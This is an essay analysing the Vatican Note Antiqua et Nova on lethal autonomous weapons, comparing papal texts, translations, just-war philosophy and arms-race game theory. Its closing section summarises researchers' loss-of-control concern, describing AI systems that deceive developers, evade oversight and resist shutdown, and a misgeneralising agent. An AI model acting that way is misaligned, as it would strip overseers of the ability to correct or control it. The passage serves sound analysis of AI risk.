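# Antiqua et Nova on autonomous weapons, AI arms races and catastrophic risk

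## The 2025 Vatican Note and the papal statements it draws on

*Antiqua et Nova* is a document on artificial intelligence that two departments of the Holy See published on 28 January 2025. The Holy See is the government of the Catholic Church and takes part in international diplomacy much as a state does. The document is subtitled "Note on the Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Human Intelligence", and most of its 117 paragraphs concern the nature of intelligence and the effects of AI on work, schools, medicine, privacy and faith. Paragraphs 98 to 103 concern war. In them, the two departments support a prohibition on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify and strike targets without direct human intervention. They also warn of an arms race and write that the "existential risk" some AI researchers describe demands serious attention.

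Pope Francis and his diplomats had already made most of the Note's points about autonomous weapons in the year or so before its publication in January 2025. The teaching on war behind those points goes back to the 1960s and earlier.

### Authorship and authority

The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican department responsible for Catholic teaching, issued the Note jointly with the Dicastery for Culture and Education. The two prefects, Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and José Tolentino de Mendonça, signed it with two secretaries, Armando Matteo for the doctrinal section and Paul Tighe for the culture section. They intended it first for those who hand on the faith, such as parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, and then for a wider public.

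According to the Note's closing formula, Francis approved it at an audience with the four signatories on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication. Canon lawyers call this approval "in common form", which means the text has the pope's backing but remains the act of the dicasteries. Approval "in specific form" would have made it the pope's own act, but that requires an express formula to that effect, which the Note lacks.

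The pope's approval still gives the Note some authority. *Donum Veritatis*, an instruction that the doctrinal department issued in 1990, says that the department's documents share in the pope's ordinary teaching authority when he has expressly approved them. Catholics owe such teaching a religious assent of mind and will, which is less than the faith that dogma requires. The instruction also distinguishes moral principles from judgments about changing circumstances, and acknowledges that church documents making such judgments may have deficiencies. The paragraphs on war include both the principle that no one may deliberately kill the innocent and the forecast that autonomous weapons will set off an arms race. A Catholic with better information could dispute the forecast without dissenting from doctrine.

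An encyclical, a formal teaching letter that a pope issues in his own name, carries more authority than a dicastery's note. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, issued the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026. *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) describes it as building on the church's long-held position. The authority of a papal speech is harder to rank. Unlike the Note, a speech is the pope's own act, but he composes it for one audience and one occasion. The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's Catholic bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, told Catholics to judge a pope's intention by the kind of document, how often he repeats a teaching and his manner of speaking. The appeal about autonomous weapons has been repeated often, which gives it weight by at least that measure, though none of these texts binds a government.

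### Paragraphs 98 to 103

Antiqua et Nova describes peace in paragraph 98 as more than the absence of war or a balance of power. It says that peace rests on justice, patient diplomacy and respect for every person, and that the means used to keep it can never excuse oppression.

In paragraph 99, the dicasteries grant that AI's powers of analysis could help nations seek peace, but they object that operating weapons remotely already dulls people's sense of the damage they do. They also argue that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, which undermines the principle that armed force is legitimate only in self-defence and as a last resort, and that these weapons could start an arms race.

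The central demand is in paragraph 100, where the dicasteries repeat Francis's call to reconsider the development of lethal autonomous weapons and prohibit their use, because these weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgment.

In paragraph 101, *Antiqua et Nova* says it is a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines that kill on a large scale. It also takes seriously researchers' fears for the survival of entire regions or of humanity.

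In paragraph 102 they rank another danger as more pressing, namely that people with bad intentions will misuse AI. Past atrocities are their evidence.

Paragraph 103 ends the passage by calling for a clear stand against every application of technology that inherently threatens human life and dignity. The dicasteries add that AI in armaments should undergo the strictest ethical scrutiny.

### The sources in the footnotes

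Footnotes 179 to 193 support these paragraphs, and all fifteen cite church sources: Augustine, the Second Vatican Council, the Catechism, three recent popes, an earlier declaration of the doctrinal dicastery and a Holy See statement at the United Nations. The sentence about AI researchers and existential risk has no footnote, so readers cannot tell which researchers it refers to.

The most authoritative of these sources is *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), a constitution of the Second Vatican Council. In its chapter on peace in the nuclear age, the council accepted that governments may defend themselves once every peaceful means has failed (paragraph 79). It condemned any act of war aimed indiscriminately at destroying whole cities or large areas with their people, and called for an evaluation of war "with an entirely new attitude" (paragraph 80). It described the arms race as a trap for humanity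 and asked for disarmament by agreement, at an equal pace and with workable safeguards (paragraph 81). The opening of the Note's paragraph 98 closely follows the council's paragraph 78, and the Note's paragraph 101 quotes the phrase about a new attitude.

However, the council condemned acts of indiscriminate destruction. It did not call for a ban on any class of weapon, and it did not rule on nuclear deterrence. Its condemnation does not appear to cover an autonomous weapon that strikes one chosen person, so *Antiqua et Nova* had to rely on Francis for the case against autonomous weapons as such.

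Most of that case comes from his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (Francis, 2023). The sixth of its eight sections is largely about weapons. The Note takes from that section the sentence on remote control, the phrase about grave ethical concern, the claim that moral judgment is uniquely human, and the worry about weapons in the wrong hands. But the dicasteries changed what "grave ethical concern" refers to, from *research* on lethal autonomous weapons, including the weaponisation of AI, to the weapons themselves (paragraph 100). Francis was therefore sterner about research than the Note is, but his demands were milder. He called for human oversight of weapon systems and, in section 8, for a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI in general, but not for a ban on autonomous weapons.

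Holy See diplomats carried the message into disarmament talks within weeks. Merlo (2024), in *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*, reported that Archbishop Ettore Balestrero had pressed a UN expert group on the subject. On 3 April 2024 the Holy See addressed the UN Disarmament Commission in New York, and the dicasteries quote that speech in footnote 186. The Holy See's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* (2024) makes a conditional objection that autonomous weapons would raise fundamental ethical concerns if they lacked appropriate human control, since such systems can never be morally responsible subjects capable of complying with the laws of war. The delegation used the words of the peace message to ask for oversight, and again did not ask for a ban.

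The Note's call for a ban repeats one that Francis made in his address to the Group of Seven (G7) summit at Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy on 14 June 2024. He was the first pope to attend a G7 summit. The official English text is in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). Francis first described AI as a tool, like a flint knife that can cut hides or kill. He then qualified the comparison, because a knife does only what its user does with it, while an AI system can adapt to its task and select among options. He called this selection a "choice", a technical matter of criteria or statistics, and distinguished it from a "decision", which requires practical wisdom and belongs to human beings. His passage on weapons applies this distinction.

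Francis read only part of the speech aloud because of time limits (America, 2024), and the full text went into the official record. The Holy See Press Office (2024) also published the spoken version, which includes the weapons passage word for word but omits the warning that neither users nor programmers will fully control advanced AI.

### The G7 address and paragraph 100

Paragraph 100 largely reports what Francis told the G7. He had asked the leaders to reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", beginning with a commitment to more human control. Antiqua et Nova paraphrases this as a call to reconsider the weapons' development and prohibit their use, then quotes his words on control directly.

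Both texts call for an end to the use of autonomous weapons but ask only that their development be reconsidered. A government that reconsidered and then continued its research would not have defied the letter of either. News reports sometimes missed this distinction. The USCCB's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024), a Catholic News Service story on the US bishops' conference site, reports that Francis called for an "outright ban" of certain applications and gives these weapons as the example. That is fair if it refers to use. A state could still keep a banned weapon in reserve, and neither text demands that it stop, though one can argue that a serious ban on use would also curb development because states have little reason to build weapons they may never fire.

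Five months before the Note appeared, the Holy See had already called for stronger measures than the Note contains. On 26 August 2024 Balestrero spoke in Geneva to the expert group that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons and decide by consensus. Balestrero (2024), in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, quoted the G7 passage and asked for a legally binding instrument and, until states had agreed one, an immediate moratorium on both development and use. In another statement the Holy See welcomed the UN Secretary-General's recommendation that states conclude such an instrument by 2026, for weapons that operate without human control or supervision. Paragraphs 98 to 103 of the Note mention neither a treaty nor a moratorium. The most likely reason is that the Note is written for readers such as parents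 and pastors, who do not negotiate arms treaties.

In its arguments the Note is the fuller text. The speech contains no definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and paragraph 100 supplies one. Three further elements are missing from the speech altogether:

- the principle of last resort, for which the dicasteries cite the Catechism;
- the arms race, for which they cite *Gaudium et Spes*;
- existential risk, a phrase they take from AI researchers and connect to older church warnings about uncontrollable weapons.

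Paragraph 101 connects autonomous weapons with human extinction. Two passages in Francis's own texts are faint precedents, but neither makes this connection. He told the G7 that people could use nuclear fusion to reduce the planet to ashes, but as an example of a tool with good and bad uses. The peace message opens by saying that some technological options "may pose a risk to our survival", but he was referring to modern technology in general.

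### "Proper" and "meaningful" human control

"Meaningful human control" has been a standard phrase in the international debate on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The official English text of the G7 address uses "proper human control" instead, and the Note repeats it. A reader who knows the debate could take this as a deliberate move away from the campaigners' phrase.

The Italian original rules that out. In *Papa Francesco partecipa alla sessione del G7 sull'intelligenza artificiale*, which the Holy See Press Office marks as originally Italian, Francis (2024) asked for "un sempre maggiore e significativo controllo umano". *Significativo* is the ordinary Italian word for "meaningful". The official French version has *significatif*, and the Italian news agency ANSA (2024) translated the phrase as "more and more meaningful human control". The Italian text of the Note, which the Holy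 See Press Office (2025) published with the English as a translation, also has *significativo*. So "proper" is a translator's choice, and the English version of the speech uses it twice, both times for *significativo*.

| Text | Word for the human role | Request about the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Francis, peace message, December 2023 | "adequate, meaningful and consistent" oversight | Ensure oversight |
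| Holy See, New York, April 2024 | "appropriate" control, plus the peace message's phrase | Ensure oversight |
| Francis, G7 address in Italian, June 2024 | *significativo* | Rethink development and use, so as to ban use |
| Holy See Press Office, G7 address in English | "proper" | Reconsider development and use, "ultimately" ban use |
| Balestrero, Geneva, August 2024 | "proper", quoting the G7 address | Binding instrument; moratorium on development and use |
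| Holy See Press Office, the Note in Italian, January 2025 | *significativo* | Rethink development, so as to ban use |
| Holy See, the Note in English, January 2025 | "proper" | Reconsider development, prohibit use |

The translation still had some effect. Balestrero quoted the English wording in Geneva, and in the same speech he asked for more clarity about what "appropriate control" and "human judgement" mean in the draft the states were considering. By then, the Holy See had itself used five adjectives in English (adequate, meaningful, consistent, appropriate and proper) without defining any of them.

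The English G7 text also adds the word "ultimately", which can suggest that a ban is a distant last stage. In Italian, Francis spoke of rethinking these weapons *per bandirne l'uso*, "in order to ban their use", starting at once with more human control. The Note's English version omits "ultimately" and so is closer to what he said.

Elsewhere in the passage, the English and Italian versions of the Note differ in strength, and neither is consistently stronger. The English text of paragraph 99 describes autonomous weapons as "potentially" multiplying the instruments of war and "precipitating" an arms race. The Italian lacks "potentially" and uses *accelerando* ("accelerating"), which suits a race already under way. The English is stronger on the consequences for human rights, with "catastrophic" where the Italian has *devastanti* ("devastating"). The difference matters most in paragraph 101,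 where existential risk is a "danger" in English and an *eventualità* (a possibility) in Italian.

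## Lethal autonomous weapons and human control

Behind these differences of wording is a single argument, which the dicasteries compress into the two sentences of paragraph 100 and a quotation from Francis. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision to kill a human being requires moral judgment.
2. Machines lack the capacity for moral judgment.
3. Therefore no machine may make a decision to kill a human being.

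The dicasteries state the second premise and give the conclusion in Francis's words: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." They leave the first premise unstated, presumably because they expected few readers to dispute it. The argument doesn't depend on accuracy, so if it is sound, it rules out even a weapon that never hits the wrong person.

### The Note's view of intelligence

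The second premise comes from the Note's account of intelligence, which takes up much of its first half. The Note describes human intelligence as a faculty of the whole person (paragraph 10) that grows out of bodily experience, emotion, relationships and a personal history (paragraphs 31 and 32). AI researchers use the word more narrowly, for the performance of tasks. The Turing test, for example, counts a machine as intelligent if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's, however the machine produces that behaviour. Moral judgment belongs only to human intelligence, because it takes a conscience, freedom and the acceptance of consequences (paragraph 39).

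In paragraph 32 of Antiqua et Nova, the dicasteries write that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. They do not mean that machines could do so later, because they write in note 10 that even if a future artificial general intelligence (a system able to perform any intellectual task a person can) appeared truly intelligent, it would "still remain functional in nature". In paragraph 111 they add that only a human person can be morally responsible, and they quote the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it unworthy of people to shift their responsibility onto machines.

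Progress in AI therefore cannot refute the premise, because no test result would count against it. For the same reason, the premise is hard to defend to anyone who does not share the dicasteries' view of the person. A functionalist, who holds that anything that functions as a mind is a mind, would credit moral judgment to any system that reliably recognised moral reasons and acted on them. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* applies a similar standard to killing in a just war. An attack shows basic respect for dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants and minimises incidental harm to them. On that standard a weapon need only act as a responsible combatant would, although the paper leaves open whether any weapon can. The dicasteries would answer that a machine can match a good soldier's behaviour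 without judging anything.

### Four weapons

Antiqua et Nova defines lethal autonomous weapons as those that can identify and strike targets without direct human intervention, whether or not their operators use that capability. The targets need not be people, and the Note does not specify how close to the strike a person must intervene for the intervention to count as direct.

Francis accepted that machines can make technical choices, but not decisions. Here, a machine "chooses" to kill when its own technical selection determines who dies.

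The Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, can search for, evaluate, track and engage targets by itself, according to a US Navy description quoted by the roboticist Ronald Arkin in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. *Antiqua et Nova*'s definition of lethal autonomous weapons, read literally, covers the Phalanx. But the gun targets missiles rather than people, and the word "lethal" suggests that the dicasteries did not have such a weapon in mind. That conclusion would change if a crew left the gun in automatic mode and it fired on a piloted aircraft.

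The definition best fits a drone that loiters and picks its own target. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) gave an early example, a US Air Force munition called LOCAAS. Its designers meant it to search 33 square miles with laser radar, identify air defences or armoured vehicles, and attack them with whichever of three warhead settings suited the target. Officers would decide where to send such a weapon and what kinds of target it should look for, but the machine would select the particular vehicle, and therefore its crew, so it would choose to kill.

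Sparrow expected enemies to attack drones' radio links early, which gives armed forces a reason to build drones that can complete an attack without one. If an operator picks out a vehicle, the link fails, and the drone follows that vehicle and strikes it, the operator still chose the target, as with a missile that homes in on its target after launch. The operator has lost only the chance to call off the attack, though that matters a good deal if the crew tries to surrender. If the drone instead loses sight of the vehicle and finds another, the machine has chosen the target. Because the definition concerns capability, it covers a drone built to choose targets this way, even while the link is working. It probably doesn't cover a drone that can only follow the operator's target, since a person identified that target.

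The definition does not cover a targeting system whose proposals a person approves within seconds, because approval is a direct human intervention. The person formally makes the choice, but whether they exercise any judgment depends on how much they can check in that time.

### Judgment supplied in advance

If machines cannot make decisions, every killing by a machine must result from a decision that somebody made. *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (Robillard, 2017) develops this idea as a dilemma. If an autonomous weapon is a moral agent, it is responsible for what it does, and it may also have rights that people violate by sending it to war. If it is not, the people who built and deployed it are responsible, so far as they should have foreseen the harm and could have acted otherwise. Harm that nobody could have foreseen is an accident, like any other malfunction.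 Robillard concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us", since he sees no moral difference between a decision procedure in software and the same procedure carried out by workers in an office building.

The dicasteries agree with much of this. They write that AI systems pursue goals that humans assign them (paragraph 45) and that people who use AI are ultimately responsible for the power they delegate (paragraph 46). A critic can therefore grant both premises of paragraph 100 and still reject the ban, on the grounds that designers and commanders have supplied the moral judgment and the machine only carries it out.

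A defender of the Note can reply that an officer who sends a drone to hunt for tanks has judged that tanks in a certain area are legitimate targets, but has not judged whether one particular crew, two hours later, is trying to surrender. How much this matters depends on how much can change between the human judgment and the strike. A drone can circle over a town long enough for a great deal to change, whereas almost nothing can change while a ship's gun engages a missile.

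The reply has a problem with older weapons, because a gunner who shells a position does not judge each victim either. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, tried to explain the difference by the respect that combatants owe one another, which he thought autonomous weapons fail to convey. A published response with the same title (2016) calls the distinction between these weapons and widely accepted ones illusory. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, also observe that critics have struggled to explain why being killed by a machine should be morally different from being killed by a human combatant. Sparrow himself concedes in his paper that the case for calling the weapons evil in themselves has weaker foundations than critics have sometimes claimed, though he finds it strong enough to support a prohibition.

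Antiqua et Nova does not specify whether the first premise requires a judgment about each person killed or only a general judgment made beforehand. The first reading rules out much ordinary artillery fire, while the second may permit some autonomous weapons.

### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin approaches the first premise by asking who would protect civilians best. He begins with the conduct of human troops, citing a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Asked whether they would turn in a comrade for wounding or killing an innocent civilian, 45% of the soldiers and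 60% of the marines did not say yes.

Robots could do better, in Arkin's view, for several reasons:

- A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain.
- It feels no fear or anger.
- It need not share the human tendency under stress to fit new information to existing beliefs, which may have contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988.
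- It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can.

If autonomous weapons broke the laws of war less often than soldiers do, they would save civilian lives, and Arkin thinks there might then be a moral imperative to use them. They would not need a human being's full moral faculties.

Arkin hedges this claim heavily. His laboratory had tested only a prototype in simulation, and he listed telling combatants from civilians among the unsolved problems. He expected success only in narrow situations, and in a later article he gave the examples of clearing rooms, acting against snipers and guarding a demilitarised zone. He also supported a moratorium and held that a human must always bear responsibility for a weapon's use. But the technical problems he listed in 2010 and 2013 are a poor basis for a permanent ban, given how far AI has advanced since.

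The dicasteries' answer has to rest on principle. They hold that means matter morally as well as ends (paragraph 41), so a lower civilian death toll would not by itself make it acceptable for a machine to select who dies. The drawback is that, if Arkin is right, frightened soldiers will kill some civilians whom a machine would have spared.

A person can keep the final decision and still have most of these advantages, so less may be lost than it first appears. Operators can use better sensors and faster analysis, and the operator of a remotely piloted drone is in no danger. A machine could also block fire on a protected target, since that would not amount to choosing to kill. However, remote operation puts distance between operators and their victims, which Arkin warns encourages "numbed killing". The dicasteries make much the same complaint in paragraph 99.

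### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow's 2007 paper supports the Note's conclusion with a different argument. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so not because of a malfunction but for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow asks whom a court should try for this war crime and finds a problem with every candidate.

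The programmers could not predict or control what a system that learns from experience would do, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for the acts of their grown children. The commander accepted a risk, as one does when firing artillery, but if the machine really selects its own targets, the commander would be held responsible for choices he or she did not control. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer, and Sparrow doubts that any machine will be able to.

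Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, because killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to take the blame. He concludes that deploying the weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who must answer for the deaths.

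Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from the comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the children's killings. Handing weapons to someone who lacks the competence to use them is negligent, and the same holds for nearly autonomous robots.

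Simpson and Müller do accept a narrower gap, in which nobody is to blame for some deaths. If engineers build a bridge to the proper standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, the deaths are nobody's fault. Regulators could likewise set a reliability standard for robots. Whether armies may use the robots then depends on how fairly their use distributes risk, and Simpson and Müller think some robots would pass this test.

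On responsibility, *Antiqua et Nova* is closer to Simpson and Müller than to Sparrow. Paragraph 44 reserves "full moral causality" for persons, so a machine can never take the blame. The document acknowledges that it becomes hard to find the person responsible when nobody can reconstruct how a neural network reached its result. That is a good reason to demand systems whose workings investigators can follow, but it is not enough to justify a ban. Simpson and Müller also keep people responsible and still permit the weapons, so the ban depends on the claim about moral judgment.

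### Human approval and *Magnifica Humanitas*

When Sparrow contacted the manager of Future Combat Systems, a US Army programme that relied heavily on robots, the manager was quick to insist that a person must approve every strike. Sparrow thought this would work only for a time, because combat was becoming too fast for human decisions. Even a person who makes the final decision may depend on judgments a machine has already made. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. A pilot who fires because of a wrong symbol makes the final decision, but the AI has already made the crucial judgment that the aircraft is an enemy.

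Paragraph 100 does not define "proper" control, so it offers little help with this. Leo XIV is more specific in paragraphs 198 to 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he responds to talk of "artificial moral agents", machines that would supposedly make moral decisions themselves. He does not permit entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to such systems, whatever they are called, and adds that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable" (paragraph 198). The US bishops' backgrounder, *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (USCCB, 2026), describes moral judgment in war as "an exclusively human domain".

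Leo then sets requirements for human control. People must be able to trace a decision and identify the chain of responsibility behind it. In the sentence that Human Rights Watch quoted, he forbids delegating lethal force to "opaque or automated processes" and requires human control that is "effective, self-aware and responsible". The word "self-aware" is unusual in this debate. It suggests that the people in control must understand what they are doing when they approve a strike, not just be present.

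These requirements rule out the loitering drone, because an automated process selects the people who die. They also apply to the targeting system, which the Note's definition does not cover. A person who approves unexplained proposals every few seconds does not exercise effective control, even if a log records each approval. However, Leo sets no minimum time, so a system that shows its evidence to someone with a real opportunity to refuse could be acceptable.

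The encyclical only partly settles the case of the drone that has lost its link. It forbids the drone from switching to a new target. If the drone strikes the target its operator picked, investigators can trace the decision to a person, but Leo does not specify whether control must last until impact. The ship's gun is probably permissible, since destroying a missile kills nobody. Read literally, the encyclical could rule out the gun because the destruction is "irreversible", but it is hard to believe that Leo meant to leave sailors undefended.

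### Albert's case for military AI

Craig Douglas Albert (2026), in *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, accepts Leo's concern for human dignity but concludes from it that democratic countries should continue developing military AI, with much stronger guardrails. Albert, who directs the graduate programmes in intelligence and security studies at Augusta University, writes that as a Catholic he receives the encyclical with deep reverence.

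Albert starts from self-defence, a right that Leo also upholds. Governments protect human dignity partly by defending people against aggressors, and Albert believes that the great powers have already begun an AI arms race. If democracies refuse to use AI in war, they will not keep it off the battlefield, and they could leave their citizens exposed to less scrupulous attackers. Those citizens have the same dignity as anyone an AI-assisted weapon might kill. Abstaining can therefore lead to innocent deaths too, and Albert looks for what he calls the path of less harm. He also disputes Leo's view that just war theory is outdated. The theory permits force only against grave and certain aggression, after peaceful means have failed, and without causing greater evils than it prevents, so it could still restrain the use of AI.

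Arkin doubts that a ban on autonomous weapons could be enforced. He points out that Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow in 1139, and he expects a ban on autonomous weapons to fare no better than a ban on artillery would. Simpson and Müller, who defend the weapons on other grounds, are less pessimistic about bans. They cite the 1997 Ottawa Treaty against anti-personnel landmines as evidence that many states will give up a useful weapon.

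Much of what Albert wants is compatible with the encyclical, because software that analyses intelligence, intercepts missiles or proposes targets for careful human review leaves the decision to kill with a person. The two positions conflict when a country could stop a piloted attack only by letting a machine fire before anyone had time to decide. Albert's reasoning favours letting it fire if that would save more innocent people, but paragraph 198 forbids it whatever the result.

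## Arms races, existential risk and misuse

The objection to a machine choosing to kill applies even to a single weapon used once. In paragraph 99 the dicasteries make a different argument, based on what they predict governments will do once they own such weapons. Evidence can therefore count for or against this argument.

### Easier wars and the last resort

Antiqua et Nova cites Francis's remark that remote control has weakened people's sense of the damage weapons do and of their own responsibility for it. It argues that autonomous weapons make war "more viable", which works against the principle that war should be a last resort. It also warns of these weapons multiplying beyond human oversight and setting off a destabilising arms race, with catastrophic consequences for human rights.

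Francis was describing weapons whose operators still watch a screen and decide when to fire. A fully autonomous weapon has no such operator, so the argument applies to it only if ministers, generals and voters also grow detached when machines do the fighting. That is plausible, but the dicasteries do not argue for it.

For the principle of last resort they cite paragraphs 2308 to 2310 of the Catechism. Paragraph 2308 obliges governments to work to avoid war and allows them to defend themselves once peace efforts have failed. Under paragraph 2309, a government may use force only if four conditions hold together:

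- the aggressor's damage is lasting, grave and certain;
- all other means of ending it have proved impractical or ineffective;
- there are serious prospects of success;
- the use of arms will not produce evils graver than the evil it removes.

Paragraph 2310 concerns the duties of citizens and soldiers in national defence.

Autonomous weapons can make two of these conditions easier to meet. They may improve the prospects of success, and they reduce one of the evils a war would cause by keeping soldiers out of danger. But they do not affect whether negotiation could still work. The dicasteries must therefore be worried that leaders who expect few casualties on their own side will give up on alternatives to war sooner.

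Recent work supports this mostly by reasoning about incentives. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, notes that soldiers can refuse unethical orders, feel empathy for civilians or become tired, all of which slow conflict. Arkin counted a robot's lack of fear and anger as an advantage. Both points could be true, in which case autonomous weapons would lead to more battles but fewer atrocities in each. The review also cites studies in which military AI systems consistently recommended more aggressive actions than human strategists did, including nuclear escalation in simulated conflicts. Those studies are a reason not to take strategic advice from AI, but they did not test whether owning autonomous weapons makes human leaders more willing to fight.

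Although a government may send a machine into danger more readily than a pilot, it can also respond less violently to the loss of the machine. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, saying that the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found that harder to say if a crew had died.

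The evidence for an arms race is somewhat better. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) studied civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of great-power war. They judge that such conflicts are likely to accelerate military competition in AI by demonstrating new capabilities on the battlefield and spreading them. They also think crises could be harder to contain if leaders have less time to decide than the hours they usually had in the Cold War. However, better technology for managing crises could reduce the danger, and much depends on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence. Their estimates express confidence in the direction of an effect, not its size, so they support the dicasteries' forecast of a race more than the word "catastrophic".

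### An arms race between two states

*Antiqua et Nova* does not explain why governments would build weapons that leave all of them less secure. A simple example, not in the Note, shows how this can happen. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to build autonomous weapons. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for each state, where higher is better.

| | B refrains | B arms |
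|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A arms** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If state B refrains from arming, state A gets 4 by arming and 3 by refraining. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by refraining. The same is true for B, so each state does better by arming, whatever the other does. Both therefore arm and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had armed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, an essay on autonomous weapons, similarly describes arms races as easy to lose and hard to win. A state loses if it fails to compete or if the competition greatly increases the danger to both sides.

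Critics of a ban, including Albert, object that restraint favours less scrupulous rivals. In the example, this is true when one state acts alone. If A gives up its weapons while B keeps them, A drops from 2 to 1 and B rises from 2 to 4. But the dicasteries ask for a prohibition, which would bind both states and give each 3. The harder problem is that either state could then get 4 by cheating.

A treaty with inspections can remove that temptation. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating state with probability *p*, and the other state then arms too, so the cheat gets 2 instead of 4. The cheat's expected payoff is 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 4 − 2*p*. When *p* is above one half, that is less than the 3 it would get by complying. Inspections don't have to be perfect, but they have to be more reliable when cheating is more profitable. If a secret arsenal were worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors would need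 to catch more than seven cheats in eight.

Autonomous weapons are hard to inspect. Inspectors can count drones, but whether a drone waits for an operator's order or chooses its own target may depend on its software, which its owner can change after the inspectors leave. The ban in paragraph 100 adds another difficulty because it covers only use, so a state could keep the weapons ready. The Second Vatican Council had asked for disarmament with workable safeguards. Antiqua et Nova cites that passage in footnote 180, to paragraph 98, but does not repeat the call for safeguards, although the treaty in the example depends on them.

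The payoffs may also differ from those in the table. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), argues that a state unable to keep up may try to disrupt its rival's programme with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. If arming unilaterally invites such an attack, its payoff might fall from 4 to 2. Each state would then prefer to refrain as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and inspections would mainly serve to reassure them. If that trust failed, the race itself could lead to war.

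Better defences would also help. If jammers and interceptors raised a state's payoff from 1 to 2.5 when it refrains while its rival arms, that state would do better not to arm in return. Such defences are compatible with paragraph 100 as long as they destroy machines and not people. A government can therefore refuse to build autonomous weapons that kill people and still defend its citizens, though how well depends on the technology.

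### "Existential risk" in paragraph 101

The dicasteries attribute the concern about "existential risk" to "some AI researchers" and write that the danger "demands serious attention", but they do not themselves predict human extinction or give a probability. Their caution fits expert opinion, which is divided. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, reports that some experts find even human extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

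The dicasteries are concerned because it is "a small step" from machines that kill autonomously with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction. The dicasteries could mean that armies will use cheap weapons in enormous numbers, or that people will lose control of highly capable AI.

The Future of Life Institute's campaign page *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* points out that an army with twice as many guns also needs twice as many soldiers to fire them, whereas one person could activate a whole swarm of autonomous weapons. Once a drone can find and kill one person, a factory can make more such drones, and the number of people willing to take part in a massacre no longer limits how many people it can kill. An attack like this on a city would also fall under the council's condemnation of indiscriminate destruction, even if each drone aimed precisely.

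Drone swarms by themselves are a weak reason to fear human extinction. If each drone killed one person and half of them failed, killing a million people would take two million drones, and killing everyone alive would take more than sixteen billion. Nuclear weapons are a far more practical means of mass killing for any state that has them. But swarms could plausibly threaten the people of "entire regions", which the Note also counts as existential risk.

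Researchers who worry about extinction usually have loss of control in mind. Bengio and colleagues describe three things that would have to come together:

1. An AI system has the capabilities to undermine human control, such as long-term planning, deception and evading oversight.
2. It tends to use those capabilities harmfully, most likely because it is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what people intend.
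3. People deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do damage.

Misalignment can happen without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to reach a place rather than to collect the coin, and the two behaviors had looked the same during training. A mistake like this is harmless in a game, but it could be dangerous in a system that could resist correction.

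This argument does not depend on weapons. A system that no army has armed could still do serious damage through financial systems, energy grids or cloud computing. It is also not a small step from a drone that recognises tanks to a system that can deceive its developers and prevent them from shutting it down, since the drone could excel at its task without either ability. If the "small step" is read as a claim about loss of control, it is wrong about the technology, though the danger the researchers describe may be real.

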